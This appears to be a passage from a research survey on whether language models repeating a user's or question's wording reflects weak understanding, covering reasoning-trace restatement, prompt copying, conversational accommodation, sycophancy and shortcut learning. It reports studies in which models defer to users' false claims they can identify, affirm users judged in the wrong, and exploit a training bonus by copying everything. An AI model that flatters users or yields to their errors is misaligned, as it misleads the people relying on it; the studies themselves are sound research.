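A missing restatement is slightly more informative, with a ratio of 1.23 in favour of a wrong answer. But it doesn't show that the model neglected the question, because a written trace is an incomplete record of a model's computation. Zhang and colleagues found that models stored information about a question at the positions of a blank image, where they had written nothing, and could use it to answer after losing direct access to the question.

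### The likelihood gap

Hao and colleagues also wanted a finer measure than whether a restatement is there. They took each trace, removed the restatement, and calculated how probable the model considered both versions. For a trace of m tokens,

L(trace) = (1/m) × the sum of log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

likelihood gap = L(full trace) − L(trace without its restatement)

The logarithm is natural, so a gap of 2.5 means that the tokens of the full trace, which includes the restatement, were on average about 12 times as probable as those of the shortened trace.

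The gap averaged 2.52 for right answers and 2.44 for wrong ones. Hao and colleagues call this a strong correlation with correctness. It is not. The gaps within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.77, so the standardised difference between the groups is

(2.523 − 2.442) ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.1

If the gaps follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen right trace would have a larger gap than a randomly chosen wrong one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference is less than two standard errors, so it might be noise. A regression that controlled for the length of the restatement gave a firmer result (p = 0.022), in which each additional unit of gap multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.27. However, one unit is more than a standard deviation, so most traces differ by less than that.

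The gap may also measure more than the effect of restatement. By the researchers' definition, a trace without a restatement has a gap of zero. Roughly a quarter of the traces had none, but that many zeros would raise the gap's standard deviation for right answers to at least 1.39, and the reported figure is 0.78. The calculation must therefore have removed some text from those traces as well. The removed openings were also long, averaging 219 tokens, whereas adding restatements to training traces in a later experiment lengthened them by only 39 tokens on average. Different models wrote the two sets, but it seems likely that many of the removed openings contained some of the working. Removing part of the working would make the rest harder to predict, even if restatement had no effect.

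A second version of the measure covers only the reasoning after the restatement, and measures how much more probable that reasoning becomes when the restatement precedes it. This suffix-only gap was larger for wrong answers (1.29) than for correct ones (1.14). Hao and colleagues suggest that a restatement can act like confirmation bias, making a flawed line of reasoning look more plausible to the model. Whether or not this explanation is right, the difference between wrong and correct answers is nearly twice as large as in the main measure and in the opposite direction, which makes it hard to treat either difference as a sign of good reasoning.

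In the same study, Hao and colleagues found a much clearer difference in attention. The model attended more to the opening of its own trace when the trace was correct than when it was wrong, with a standardised difference of about 0.8 in the middle layers. They take this as evidence that restating the question refocuses the model on the problem. In their breakdown of the last layer, however, attention to the opening was higher in correct traces whether or not the opening restated the question, and restatement itself seemed to make little difference. The opening received 13.7% of attention in correct traces that restated the question and 13.3% in those that did not. In wrong traces, the figures were 10.5% and 9.9%.

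### Adding a restatement on purpose

Experiments that add a restatement are better evidence, because the researchers decide which traces get one. Hao and colleagues took problems that a model had answered wrongly and kept the first half of a trace without a restatement. They then had the model continue both directly and after receiving the words "now I need to look back at the question again:", with everything else the same.

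| Model | Right after continuing directly | Right after the added phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-trained Llama, 8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, without reasoning training | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The gains of 10.4 and 7.9 points are substantial, and they are much harder to explain by the difficulty of the problems. But restatement may not account for all of the improvement, because the phrase that invites the model to restate the question also interrupts a line of reasoning that was heading for a wrong answer. The experiment did not test a neutral interruption such as "let me check that", which might have produced some of the same gain.

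In a related experiment that comes closer to that comparison, the researchers added a reminder followed by the full question partway through a trace. On two sets of harder mathematics problems, the DeepSeek-trained Llama did better with this addition than with generic words such as "So" and "Hmm". The content of the question therefore seems to matter, at least for one model.

The researchers also trained models to restate the question. They had a larger model write solutions to GSM8K problems, then edited these into two nearly identical sets, one where every solution opened with a restatement and one where none did. Training on the solutions with restatements gave better results in most cases. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.2% on GSM8K with restatements and 90.8% without, and 58.8% with and 47.0% without on MathQA, another collection of mathematics questions. The exception was the DeepSeek-trained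 Llama, which scored 78.2% on GSM8K with restatements and 80.5% without under strict marking. Its two scores were nearly equal under lenient marking.

The instruction for adding a restatement also asked the larger model to repeat the question, or key parts of it, several times during the solution, so the benefit may come partly from repetition after the opening. Still, a habit of repeating the question made these models more accurate in most of the tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such repetition is a symptom of weak understanding. *EchoPrompt*'s gains from an instruction to repeat the question are also evidence against that idea.

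### Copying from long prompts

The best evidence on the other side comes from Fang and colleagues, whose overlap formula was used earlier. They tested seven reasoning models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, QwQ-32B and three versions of Qwen3.5. In their main task, GSM-Infinite, the model has to find the relevant figures in a long text full of other numbers and carry out 10 to 20 arithmetic operations. A program generates each problem, so the researchers know exactly which parts of the text matter.

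With prompts of 8,000 tokens, between 20.0% (Claude) and 43.7% (the smallest Qwen) of the 3-grams in the traces came from the prompt. All seven models copied more as the prompt grew. At 64,000 tokens, Claude's rate had risen from 20.0% to 29.7%, and Qwen-3.5-Plus's from 41.5% to 70.8%. Chance matches could explain some of the increase in 3-grams, but not the long copied runs. In the smallest Qwen's traces, 52.7% of the 10-grams came from the 64,000-token prompt.

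To see whether copying went with wrong answers, Fang and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-V3.2's traces for the longest prompts by their 10-gram overlap. Their accuracy rates and sample sizes allow us to recover the number of right and wrong answers, and from those the likelihood ratio for each range:

| 10-gram overlap | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio for a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
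| Below 0.2 | 115 | 93 | 55% | 1.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 462 | 259 | 64% | 0.7 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 12 | 93 | 11% | 9.9 |
| Above 0.6 | 0 | 16 | 0% | no right answers |

This is the tenfold ratio that the confident version of the inference requires, and it remains when we compare problems of similar difficulty. On problems with ten operations, for example, accuracy was 69% when the overlap was between 0.2 and 0.4, and 6% when it was between 0.4 and 0.6.

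But only 121 of the 1,050 traces had an overlap of 0.4 or more, and more than three-quarters of the wrong answers came from traces below that level. Below 0.4, more copying was associated with higher accuracy. At six of the seven difficulty levels, the traces that copied least did worse than those that copied a moderate amount.

Heavy copying also uses up tokens. Most of DeepSeek-V3.2's traces had about 21,000 tokens, but those with the most copying had more than 58,000. In two of the Qwen models, most of the heavily copied traces hit the length limit, and some of their answers were wrong simply because the model never finished. Claude's accuracy also fell with more copying, even though its traces did not get longer, so length is probably not the only problem. Claude's decline is weak evidence, however, because 94% of its traces had an overlap below 0.2.

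### Copying the right things

Fang and colleagues suspected that the content of the copied text mattered more than the amount. They split each prompt into the parts needed for the answer and the rest, and calculated

grounding ratio = overlap with the relevant text ÷ overlap with the irrelevant text

using 10-grams. If 12% of a trace's 10-grams occur in the relevant text and 4% in the irrelevant text, the ratio is 3. DeepSeek-V3.2's right answers tended to have higher ratios than its wrong ones. They copied more of the relevant text and less of the irrelevant text. Five of the other six models showed the same pattern in their ratios, with Claude again the exception.

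They then used this idea in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a reward determines which behaviour the training strengthens. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fang and colleagues changed it to

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 0.1 × overlap with the relevant text − 0.3 × overlap with the irrelevant text

with overlap measured in 3-grams. For ordinary documents, where nobody has marked the relevant parts, they picked a few short pieces of a document first and had a model write a question answerable from those pieces alone.

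Here are the average scores of the smallest Qwen on four tests with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens:

| Reward during training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Right answers only | 78.5 |
| Right answers, plus a bonus for copying relevant text | 73.4 |
| Right answers, minus a penalty for copying irrelevant text | 72.0 |
| Right answers, with both the bonus and the penalty | 81.3 |

The bonus alone made the model worse, apparently because copying everything is an easy way to earn it. The penalty alone also made the model worse, and Fang and colleagues think it discouraged all copying, including useful copying. Only the combination helped, raising the same model's average on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens from 70.2 with the usual reward to 74.8. This 4.6-point gain was the largest in the study. Two larger models gained 2.1 and 2.8 points at that length.

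The training results suggest that copying is more than a bad habit, since penalizing irrelevant copying was not a safe improvement. Models seem to need some of the prompt's wording in their traces to work with it, and seem to do badly when they can't identify the parts worth repeating. The combined reward did reduce copying overall. In a medium-sized Qwen, the 3-gram overlap on a retrieval test was 27.0%, compared with 35.7% after training on right answers only, and the traces were shorter.

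### How the findings fit together

Hao and colleagues studied restatements of a few sentences. The openings they removed averaged only 219 tokens, even though these probably included some of the model's working. DeepSeek-V3.2's traces with the most copying contained more than 30,000 tokens of text from the prompt. The two studies roughly agree in the range where they are at all comparable, since moderate copying went with slightly better answers in both.

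The tasks also differ in how much irrelevant text a model could copy. Nearly every sentence of a grade-school word problem contains something the solver needs, so a model that restates the whole problem copies mostly relevant text. But a 64,000-token GSM-Infinite prompt is nearly all filler, so a model that copies indiscriminately fills its trace with numbers it should ignore.

A restated question at the top of a trace should therefore barely change anyone's opinion of the answer. Pages of copied prompt are a good reason to expect a wrong answer, at least on problems like these, but it is less clear whether they are also a sign that the model misunderstood the question. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a model had to find the three most frequent words in a long sequence of made-up ones. Its trace began, correctly, "The user wants to find the three most frequently occurring words".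 The model then started listing the words to count them, and copied the input until it ran out of space without giving an answer. The trace had a 97.6% overlap with the prompt. By the four abilities, the model failed to act correctly, but it had evidently recognised what the user was asking for. After training on right answers only, the model no longer copied the input. Instead, it repeated one of the made-up words, "hldjac", until it reached the same limit, with an overlap of 0%.

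## Repeating the user in conversation

In the reasoning experiments, the user only posed a problem. In conversation, users also voice opinions, make up names for things and get facts wrong, and a model can repeat all of these. Some of this repetition is ordinary in conversation, including between people, but some is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

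### Words, stance and claims

Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics cure colds, so I was right to shout at the doctor who refused me." The message makes a false factual claim, since viruses cause colds and antibiotics work only against bacteria. It also takes a stance, a judgment about the user's own behaviour. A reply can adopt the user's wording, stance and claim independently:

| Reply | User's wording? | User's stance? | User's claim? | Overlap rate (n = 3) |
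| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antibiotics cure colds, so you were right to shout at the doctor who refused you. | yes | yes | yes | 62% |
| Those drugs do clear up a cold, and yelling at a GP for saying no was fair. | no | yes | yes | 0% |
| Antibiotics cure colds, but you were wrong to shout at the doctor who refused you. | mostly | no | yes | 46% |
| Antibiotics don't cure colds, but you were right to shout at the doctor who refused you. | mostly | yes | no | 43% |
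| Antibiotics don't cure colds, and you were wrong to shout at the doctor who refused you. | mostly | no | no | 36% |

The only good reply is the last one, and more than a third of its 3-grams come from the user. The reply about yelling at a GP agrees with everything the user said but shares no 3-grams with their message.

The three are harder to separate when a single word implies a claim. If a user complains that a colleague "sabotaged" a project and the model answers "Before you report that your colleague sabotaged the project, collect the emails", the answer assumes that the colleague did it on purpose, which "Before you report the delay" would not have done.

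### Why people reuse each other's words

Psychologists study shared wording with reference games, in which one player describes a figure so that a partner can pick it out. Many of these games use tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes, because they have no standard names. A pair may start with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and end up with "the dinosaur". Brennan and Clark (1996) called a pair's temporary agreement on what to call something a conceptual pact. Repeating the agreed name is quick and unlikely to confuse the partner, who might wonder whether a new name refers to a different figure.

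People also shift toward a partner's words, grammar or style without any agreement between them. This is called accommodation. According to *Navigating the Synchrony-Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (2025), people do this largely without noticing, and matching on small words such as pronouns and articles is associated with better rapport and more stable relationships. Too much accommodation can backfire if the partner finds it insincere.

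Psychologists disagree about why speakers reuse each other's words. Some think speakers cooperate deliberately to build up common ground. Others favour priming, in which hearing a word or construction makes it temporarily easier to produce, and which would require little understanding. But to correctly reuse a name agreed on with a partner, a speaker has to remember which figure the partner took it to mean, so at least some human reuse depends on having understood the partner.

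### How much models accommodate

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 take over one speaker's part in human conversations from three collections: everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. They compared each model's reply with the original speaker's line at that point and with a random line from the same collection. With 16 models and three collections, there were 48 comparisons for each measure.

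In 41 of the 48 comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than a random line did. In 38, they reused more than the original human speaker did. The models reused more proper names than the random line did in every comparison, but more than the human speaker did in only 17.

The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the same data allow a rough check of the claim in step (3) that weaker models repeat more. Larger models accommodated slightly less on several measures, but the differences were not statistically significant, and size made little difference to plain reuse of words. Extra training in following instructions mattered more than size, reducing accommodation on most measures but making the models repeat proper names more.

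These models were only continuing other people's conversations. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined real ones between users and ChatGPT. For each of the 100 most frequent nouns, the study calculated

convergence = P(reply uses the noun | the partner has just used it) − P(reply uses the noun)

For example, if ChatGPT uses "car" in 5% of all its replies but in 50% of its replies to messages that contain "car", its score for that noun is 0.45. The study scored function words, such as pronouns and articles, in the same way. These are the averages for English:

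| Speaker | Nouns | Function words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, replying to users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users, replying to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| People answering technical-support questions | 0.103 | 0.020 |

Blevins concludes that ChatGPT "overconverges" toward its users, and finds the same asymmetry in all eight languages studied. ChatGPT's role of answering questions can't fully explain this, because people who answered technical questions scored only 0.103. Length may explain more of it, since a long reply on the user's subject has more room for the user's nouns. Exchanges with ChatGPT averaged about 430 tokens, compared with about 40 for technical-support exchanges. The conversations come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

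Models also adapt their grammar to their conversation partner. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different writing styles and had every pair discuss what makes a day good. For grammatical patterns in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used the same pattern in the first half and, for comparison, whether a speaker in an unrelated conversation had. Being in the same conversation raised the odds of a match by about 22% for a pattern of average frequency (a regression coefficient of 0.198). In 650 telephone calls between people, the figure was about 26% (0.228).

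Despite this resemblance, models and people may accommodate for different reasons. Kandra and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o simply conditions its writing on the conversation so far, of which it can retain far more word for word than a person can.

### The random-partner control

The comparison with unrelated conversations matters even more for words than for grammar, because two people who describe the same figure will share some words even if they have never spoken to each other. Researchers combine turns from different conversations about the same thing and measure the overlap again to find out how much reuse depends on the partner. Any overlap that remains must come from the task or from a shared vocabulary.

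Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, applied this control to a tangram game played by 42 pairs of people and 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents. To make an artificial pair, they matched rounds from two real pairs who had described the same figure at a similar point in their games. Both speakers in the artificial pair had talked about the figure before, but not with each other. The researchers counted a turn as shared if it contained an expression that both members of the pair had used. They treated near-equivalents, such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape", as the same expression.

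| | People | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds solved | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Average length of a turn | about 7 tokens | about 59 tokens |
| Odds ratio for a shared turn, real against artificial pairs | 6.85 | 1.26 |
| 95% confidence interval | 6.51 to 7.20 | 0.99 to 1.61 |

In real pairs, people reused their partner's wording in about one turn in five. The odds ratio of 6.85 implies a rate of about one in 28 in artificial pairs, so people's reuse depended heavily on whom they were talking to. GPT-5 reused its partner's wording in about 98% of turns, whether the partner was real or artificial. The interval for its odds ratio includes 1, which is consistent with no difference between the two.

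People also shortened their descriptions over a game more than GPT-5 did. They settled on names like "the batman", and by the end were using about 30% as many content words as at the start. GPT-5 kept producing descriptions such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", and its content word count never fell much below 90% of its initial level.

GPT-5's high overlap in this game is therefore no evidence that it adapted to its partner. But the result is also only weak evidence that GPT-5 failed to track its partner, because overlap was 98% even with a random partner and had almost no room to rise. GPT-5's random partner was also another copy of GPT-5, which would tend to choose the same words, whereas a human's random partner was a different person. Some of the gap between real and artificial human pairs may also come from the length of the games, since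 real pairs played 78 rounds on average and artificial pairs only ten, which gave the real pairs much more time to build up shared expressions.

The control is even weaker evidence of whether GPT-5 understood the descriptions. To solve a round, the guesser has to match a description to the right figure on a board of 20, and GPT-5 did that in 95% of rounds. A player can understand "the crown with a notch" without remembering who said it first. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions about machine comprehension from findings like theirs.

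### When the model doesn't pick up the user's words

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that included pairs of a person and a model, which matter most for chatbots. People played a tangram game with another person or with GPT-5, without being told which, and GPT-5 also played with copies of itself. Each pair described the same ten figures five times. For each description, the researchers counted the different words it shared with the pair's previous description of the same figure, then divided by the total number of different words in the two.

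| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block | Word overlap in the last block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | about twice that of two people |

The mixed pairs, each a person and GPT-5, reused the fewest words and made the most mistakes. In many of their games, the person offered a short name for a figure and GPT-5 didn't adopt it. The pairs made up of two GPT-5 instances reused the most words and were the most accurate by the end. We would expect the opposite if repetition were a sign of poor understanding, although comparing different kinds of pair can't establish that the reuse caused the success.

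When GPT-5 played with a copy of itself, it changed its description of a figure less if the previous description had worked. It seems to have been tracking what its partner understood, which the random-partner control had failed to detect. With human partners, GPT-5's descriptions showed no such difference.

The researchers then told GPT-5 to use comparisons such as "leaping dancer" and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became as short as a person's, and in mixed pairs it stuck more closely to descriptions that had worked. Accuracy improved somewhat, but both accuracy and word overlap remained lower than in human pairs. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see. A person and GPT-5 may choose to name different features of the same figure, so reusing each other's words would not be enough.

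### When the model takes over the partner's role

Some mirroring goes well beyond wording and is harder to reconcile with understanding. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate with each other, for example as a hotel and a customer booking a room. Sometimes the customer agent began to talk and act like the hotel. They call this echoing, though the agent takes over the other's role and need not copy its words. Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting.

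An agent that starts selling the room it is supposed to be buying has lost track of its task, so this is a failure of understanding by any ability-based standard. Yet the failure rates did not follow general ability. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters made this error in 11.5% of conversations, less often than many larger models, while GPT-5 had the lowest rates among OpenAI's models. Models that reasoned before answering made it 32.8% of the time, and those that did not made it 37.7% of the time. The researchers suspect that training is part of the cause, since developers train models to serve customers far more than to act as customers. The failure is also easy to miss, because the researchers counted it only in conversations that ended with a deal.

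### Repeating a mistake the model can identify

A model that repeats a user's mistake may seem to lack the correct information. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of repetition with 15 famous poems in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first confirmed that each of five chatbots could name the poet when asked neutrally. Then they wrote 300 prompts that credited the poems to other famous poets and asked for an analysis. They counted a reply as mimicry if it mentioned the wrong poet and not the right one.

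All five chatbots frequently repeated the user's mistake. When a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, a chatbot discussed the poem as Plath's even though it could identify Donne as the author. The chatbots were early models, from Claude 1.3 to GPT-4, so the result is mainly of historical interest. A more charitable reading is that the user had asked for an analysis, and a model might have treated the poet's name as part of the assignment.

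Word overlap would not reveal this mistake, because a good reply would also repeat the wrong name to correct it ("This is by John Donne, not Sylvia Plath").

In another test by Sharma and colleagues, a user challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly. Even if it always did so when it was wrong, the likelihood ratio would be 100% divided by 98%, or 1.02, so its admissions gave almost no evidence about what it knew.

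*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) extends the mimicry test to models that process sound. In this benchmark, prompts that invited a model to repeat the user's mistake reduced accuracy more than any other kind of pressure tested. In one example, a model gave up a sensible interpretation of a recording for the user's suggestion, "to find the keys", which nothing in the recording supported. In an example from another test, where the user questioned a correct answer, the model kept most of its working and changed only the last step of the arithmetic to reach the wrong number, so it could evidently still do the problem.

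Recent text models still defer to users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly without a suggested answer. When the researchers added a statement endorsing a wrong option, the models often switched to it. Their earlier correct answers make ignorance a poor explanation for the switch.

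An instruction can also remove much of the deference. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. With ordinary instructions, GPT-6 Astra gave way in 27.4% of 390 conversations and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. With instructions to put accuracy first and hold a position under pressure, the rates fell to 3.1% and 7.4%. The new instructions covered how to behave but included no facts about the users' situations, so the models must already have had most of what they needed to answer well.

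Models' reasoning traces and internal layers provide similar evidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes an experiment on models that reason about images. When researchers replaced the reasoning a model had written under pressure with what it had written without pressure, the model recovered most of the answers it had lost on one reasoning-heavy task. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research on seven model families, in which models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user wrote "I believe the answer is X". That research traced the agreement to late layers of the networks, where the user's belief overrode facts the model had learned.

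These results make a strong case that a model can repeat an error it is able to identify. In such cases the repetition reflects a disposition to defer to the user, and we can't infer from it that the model lacks the knowledge. Calling this a disposition need not imply a motive. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues for calling models "complacent" toward what users tell them, because a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage and a language model has no interests to advance.

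### Taking the user's side in other words

Sycophancy can occur without a factual claim. In social sycophancy, a model affirms the user's actions or self-image when criticism would be more appropriate. The main study of this is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). It compared how often 11 models and people affirmed what a user had done or planned to do, using three sets of messages. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people.

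One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers selected posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o took the user's side, mostly in its own words, calling their intention to clean up "commendable" and saying it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

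The researchers also had 800 participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better. A separate experiment varied whether the replies sounded warm or machine-like, and this made no significant difference to these judgments, so the effect came from the stance of the replies.

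Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Readers are therefore suspicious of the wrong thing if they worry when a model repeats their words but relax when it agrees with them in different words. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. All participants were in the United States, and the forum's verdicts reflect its members' norms. The experiments also had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

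A model can side with a user without repeating any of the user's words. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four newer models two versions of the same dispute, each told from one party's side. In one pair, the first version comes from a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the second comes from the mother, who asks whether she was wrong to go. The models could answer only with a label for "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong". A model that answers "not in the wrong" to both parties contradicts itself, regardless of who was right.

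DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of 1,000 pairs through the developer API, but in 43% through the public chat website. The website probably gives the model different instructions, since the model's understanding of family quarrels is unlikely to differ that much between the two. The other models differed less or in the opposite direction, so this gap is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

Klem and Peters also scored longer replies for framing, which means accepting the user's description of a situation instead of challenging it. In their example, a user dislikes that a best friend is still close to the user's ex-boyfriend. DeepSeek answers that friendships have an unspoken code and the friend is breaking it. This accepts the user's view that the friend has done something wrong and adds a rule the user never mentioned. A reply could also accept the user's framing by reusing a single word,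 as with "sabotaged", but the test doesn't record which words came from the user.

### Word reuse and sycophancy together

No published study seems to have measured word reuse and sycophancy in the same replies, though the terms some papers use can suggest otherwise. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses a sycophancy test called "Mirroring", which measures how far the user's opinion shifts the model's position, regardless of the model's wording. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses "echoes" to mean that a model gives the same answer as the user when it would otherwise have given a different one. *SWAY* (2026) connects sycophancy with the user's wording rather than the model's. It measures how a model's stance shifts when the user expresses a belief more or less firmly.

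Separate studies offer a weak hint that reusing a user's wording and sycophancy don't increase together. Blevins and colleagues found that larger models accommodated slightly less, if anything, while Klem and Peters cite earlier work in which larger models were more sycophantic. Training also seems to affect the two behaviours differently. Instruction-trained models reused less of the previous speaker's wording, but Sharma and colleagues found that the human ratings developers use in such training somewhat favour replies that match the user's views. These studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't establish much. Klem and Peters have released their 57,000 responses, including 19,000 open-ended replies, so someone could calculate the overlap without running a new experiment.

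### Whether deference is itself a failure to understand

The argument from disposition assumes that a model can understand something and still not act on it, which many people would dispute. Suppose a doctor writes in an exam that antibiotics don't cure colds, then prescribes them to every patient with a cold who insists on them. We might say that the doctor knows the fact but hasn't understood what it is for. Acting correctly is also one of the four abilities that make up understanding in this report, and a model that discusses Donne's poem as if Plath wrote it fails at it.

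Shapira and colleagues provide evidence for this objection. They argue that deference to users is part of a more general process by which models revise their answers in light of new information. Models adopted false claims more often when the claims were attributed to experts or reference works than when they came from the user. Telling a model that only an independent grader, and not the user, would see its answer made little difference. If models deferred only to gain the user's approval, they should have kept the right answer when the user would not see it. Instead, they seem to give unsupported assertions too much weight. Judging how well an assertion is supported is arguably part of understanding it.

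The same experiments show that the models gave some weight to how reliable a source was, though they changed their answers too readily. They followed a source more often when it was described as more accurate. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

It is also unclear whether instructions against sycophancy improve a model's understanding. On questions where half of the user's suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. But Opus 5 also followed trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy reduced both kinds of updating. A model can therefore look less sycophantic because it has become more stubborn, without understanding more. Pulipaka and colleagues found no such stubbornness.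 None of their models refused to change its answer when a user gave real evidence, even when instructed to put accuracy first. However, their users presented new facts, while Shapira and colleagues mostly tested assertions with a source attached.

The objection is right that deference can be a failure of understanding in the practical sense, and a model that defers to every user should score badly on acting correctly. But the failure is accepting the user's claim. A chatbot that attributed Donne's "Song" to "the poet who wrote *Ariel*" would have made the same mistake about Plath without repeating any part of her name.

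## Shallow processing that word overlap misses

A model can depend heavily on the words of a prompt without repeating any of them. Suppose someone asks whether "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor", and a model answers "yes" because every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The answer is wrong and comes from shallow processing, but it shares no words with the prompt.

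A program can count verbatim reuse in a finished reply. Reliance on the input's surface form is part of how the model produced that reply, so researchers have to vary the input to detect it. A model that doesn't rely on surface form should change its answer when the input's meaning changes and keep it when the input is only paraphrased.

### The HANS test

The question about the doctor and the actor comes from HANS, a test that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for models that judge whether one sentence implies another. Such models did well on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, but McCoy and colleagues suspected that they were answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 MNLI pairs and the wrong one for only 261. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence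 contained a negation and the second did not, so a model could get those pairs right by also learning to answer no whenever it saw a negation.

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, and word matching gives the wrong answer for half of them. Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right on the other half. On the half where word matching fails, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. One of the four, BERT, scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on pairs in which the subject and object swapped places.

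A model guessing at random about who paid whom would be right half the time, so 0% means BERT was consistently following a wrong rule. It probably had the information it needed, since the same version of BERT did well on tests of matching verbs to their subjects. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data also made the errors less severe. The shortcut therefore seems to have come largely from MNLI, not from an inability to process word order.

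### Sentence patterns tied to topics

Models can also rely on the grammar of a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If questions with this pattern are usually about countries, a model might learn to name a country whenever the pattern appears.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained three OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each topic had its own sentence pattern. A sentence about a country, for instance, might say that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. The researchers then varied the words and the pattern. These are the scores for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters:

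| Wording of the test sentence | Pattern from the right topic | Pattern from another topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same grammar | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The antonyms are the clearest sign of shallow processing. They broke the meaning of the sentence, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", and the model gave the same answer as before. (A person might also answer "France", on the assumption that the question contained a slip.)

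Random words mostly stopped the three models from giving the usual answer. The models got only 13% to 24% right, so they were evidently still using some of the words. Zewe writes in MIT News that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense, and gives the example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The scores support this for antonyms but hardly for random words.

The low scores for patterns from another topic are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The researchers deliberately made every training sentence vague, stating only that one thing was connected with another. The pattern was then the best clue to whether the answer should be, say, a country or a musical genre, so a model that learned it had learned something true about its training data. The experiment shows that models can pick up such associations, but not how often they do so from ordinary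 text.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in finished models. When they reworded instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o classified the sentiment of short texts correctly 69% of the time with patterns that counted as familiar and 36% with the others. But a pattern counted as familiar for an item if the model had already answered that item correctly with it. An instruction that led to a wrong answer for any other reason would therefore count as unfamiliar, and its synonym version would probably lead to a wrong answer too. The samples also look tiny, because all of GPT-4o's scores in this test match what 16 familiar and 14 unfamiliar cases would produce. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm what the model was trained on.

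### Finding a sentence without shared words

Shared words also help a model find information in a text. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (2021) reports that BERT models answered less accurately when a question shared fewer words with the passage. Finding information with few shared words is harder in long prompts, which give the model more text to search.

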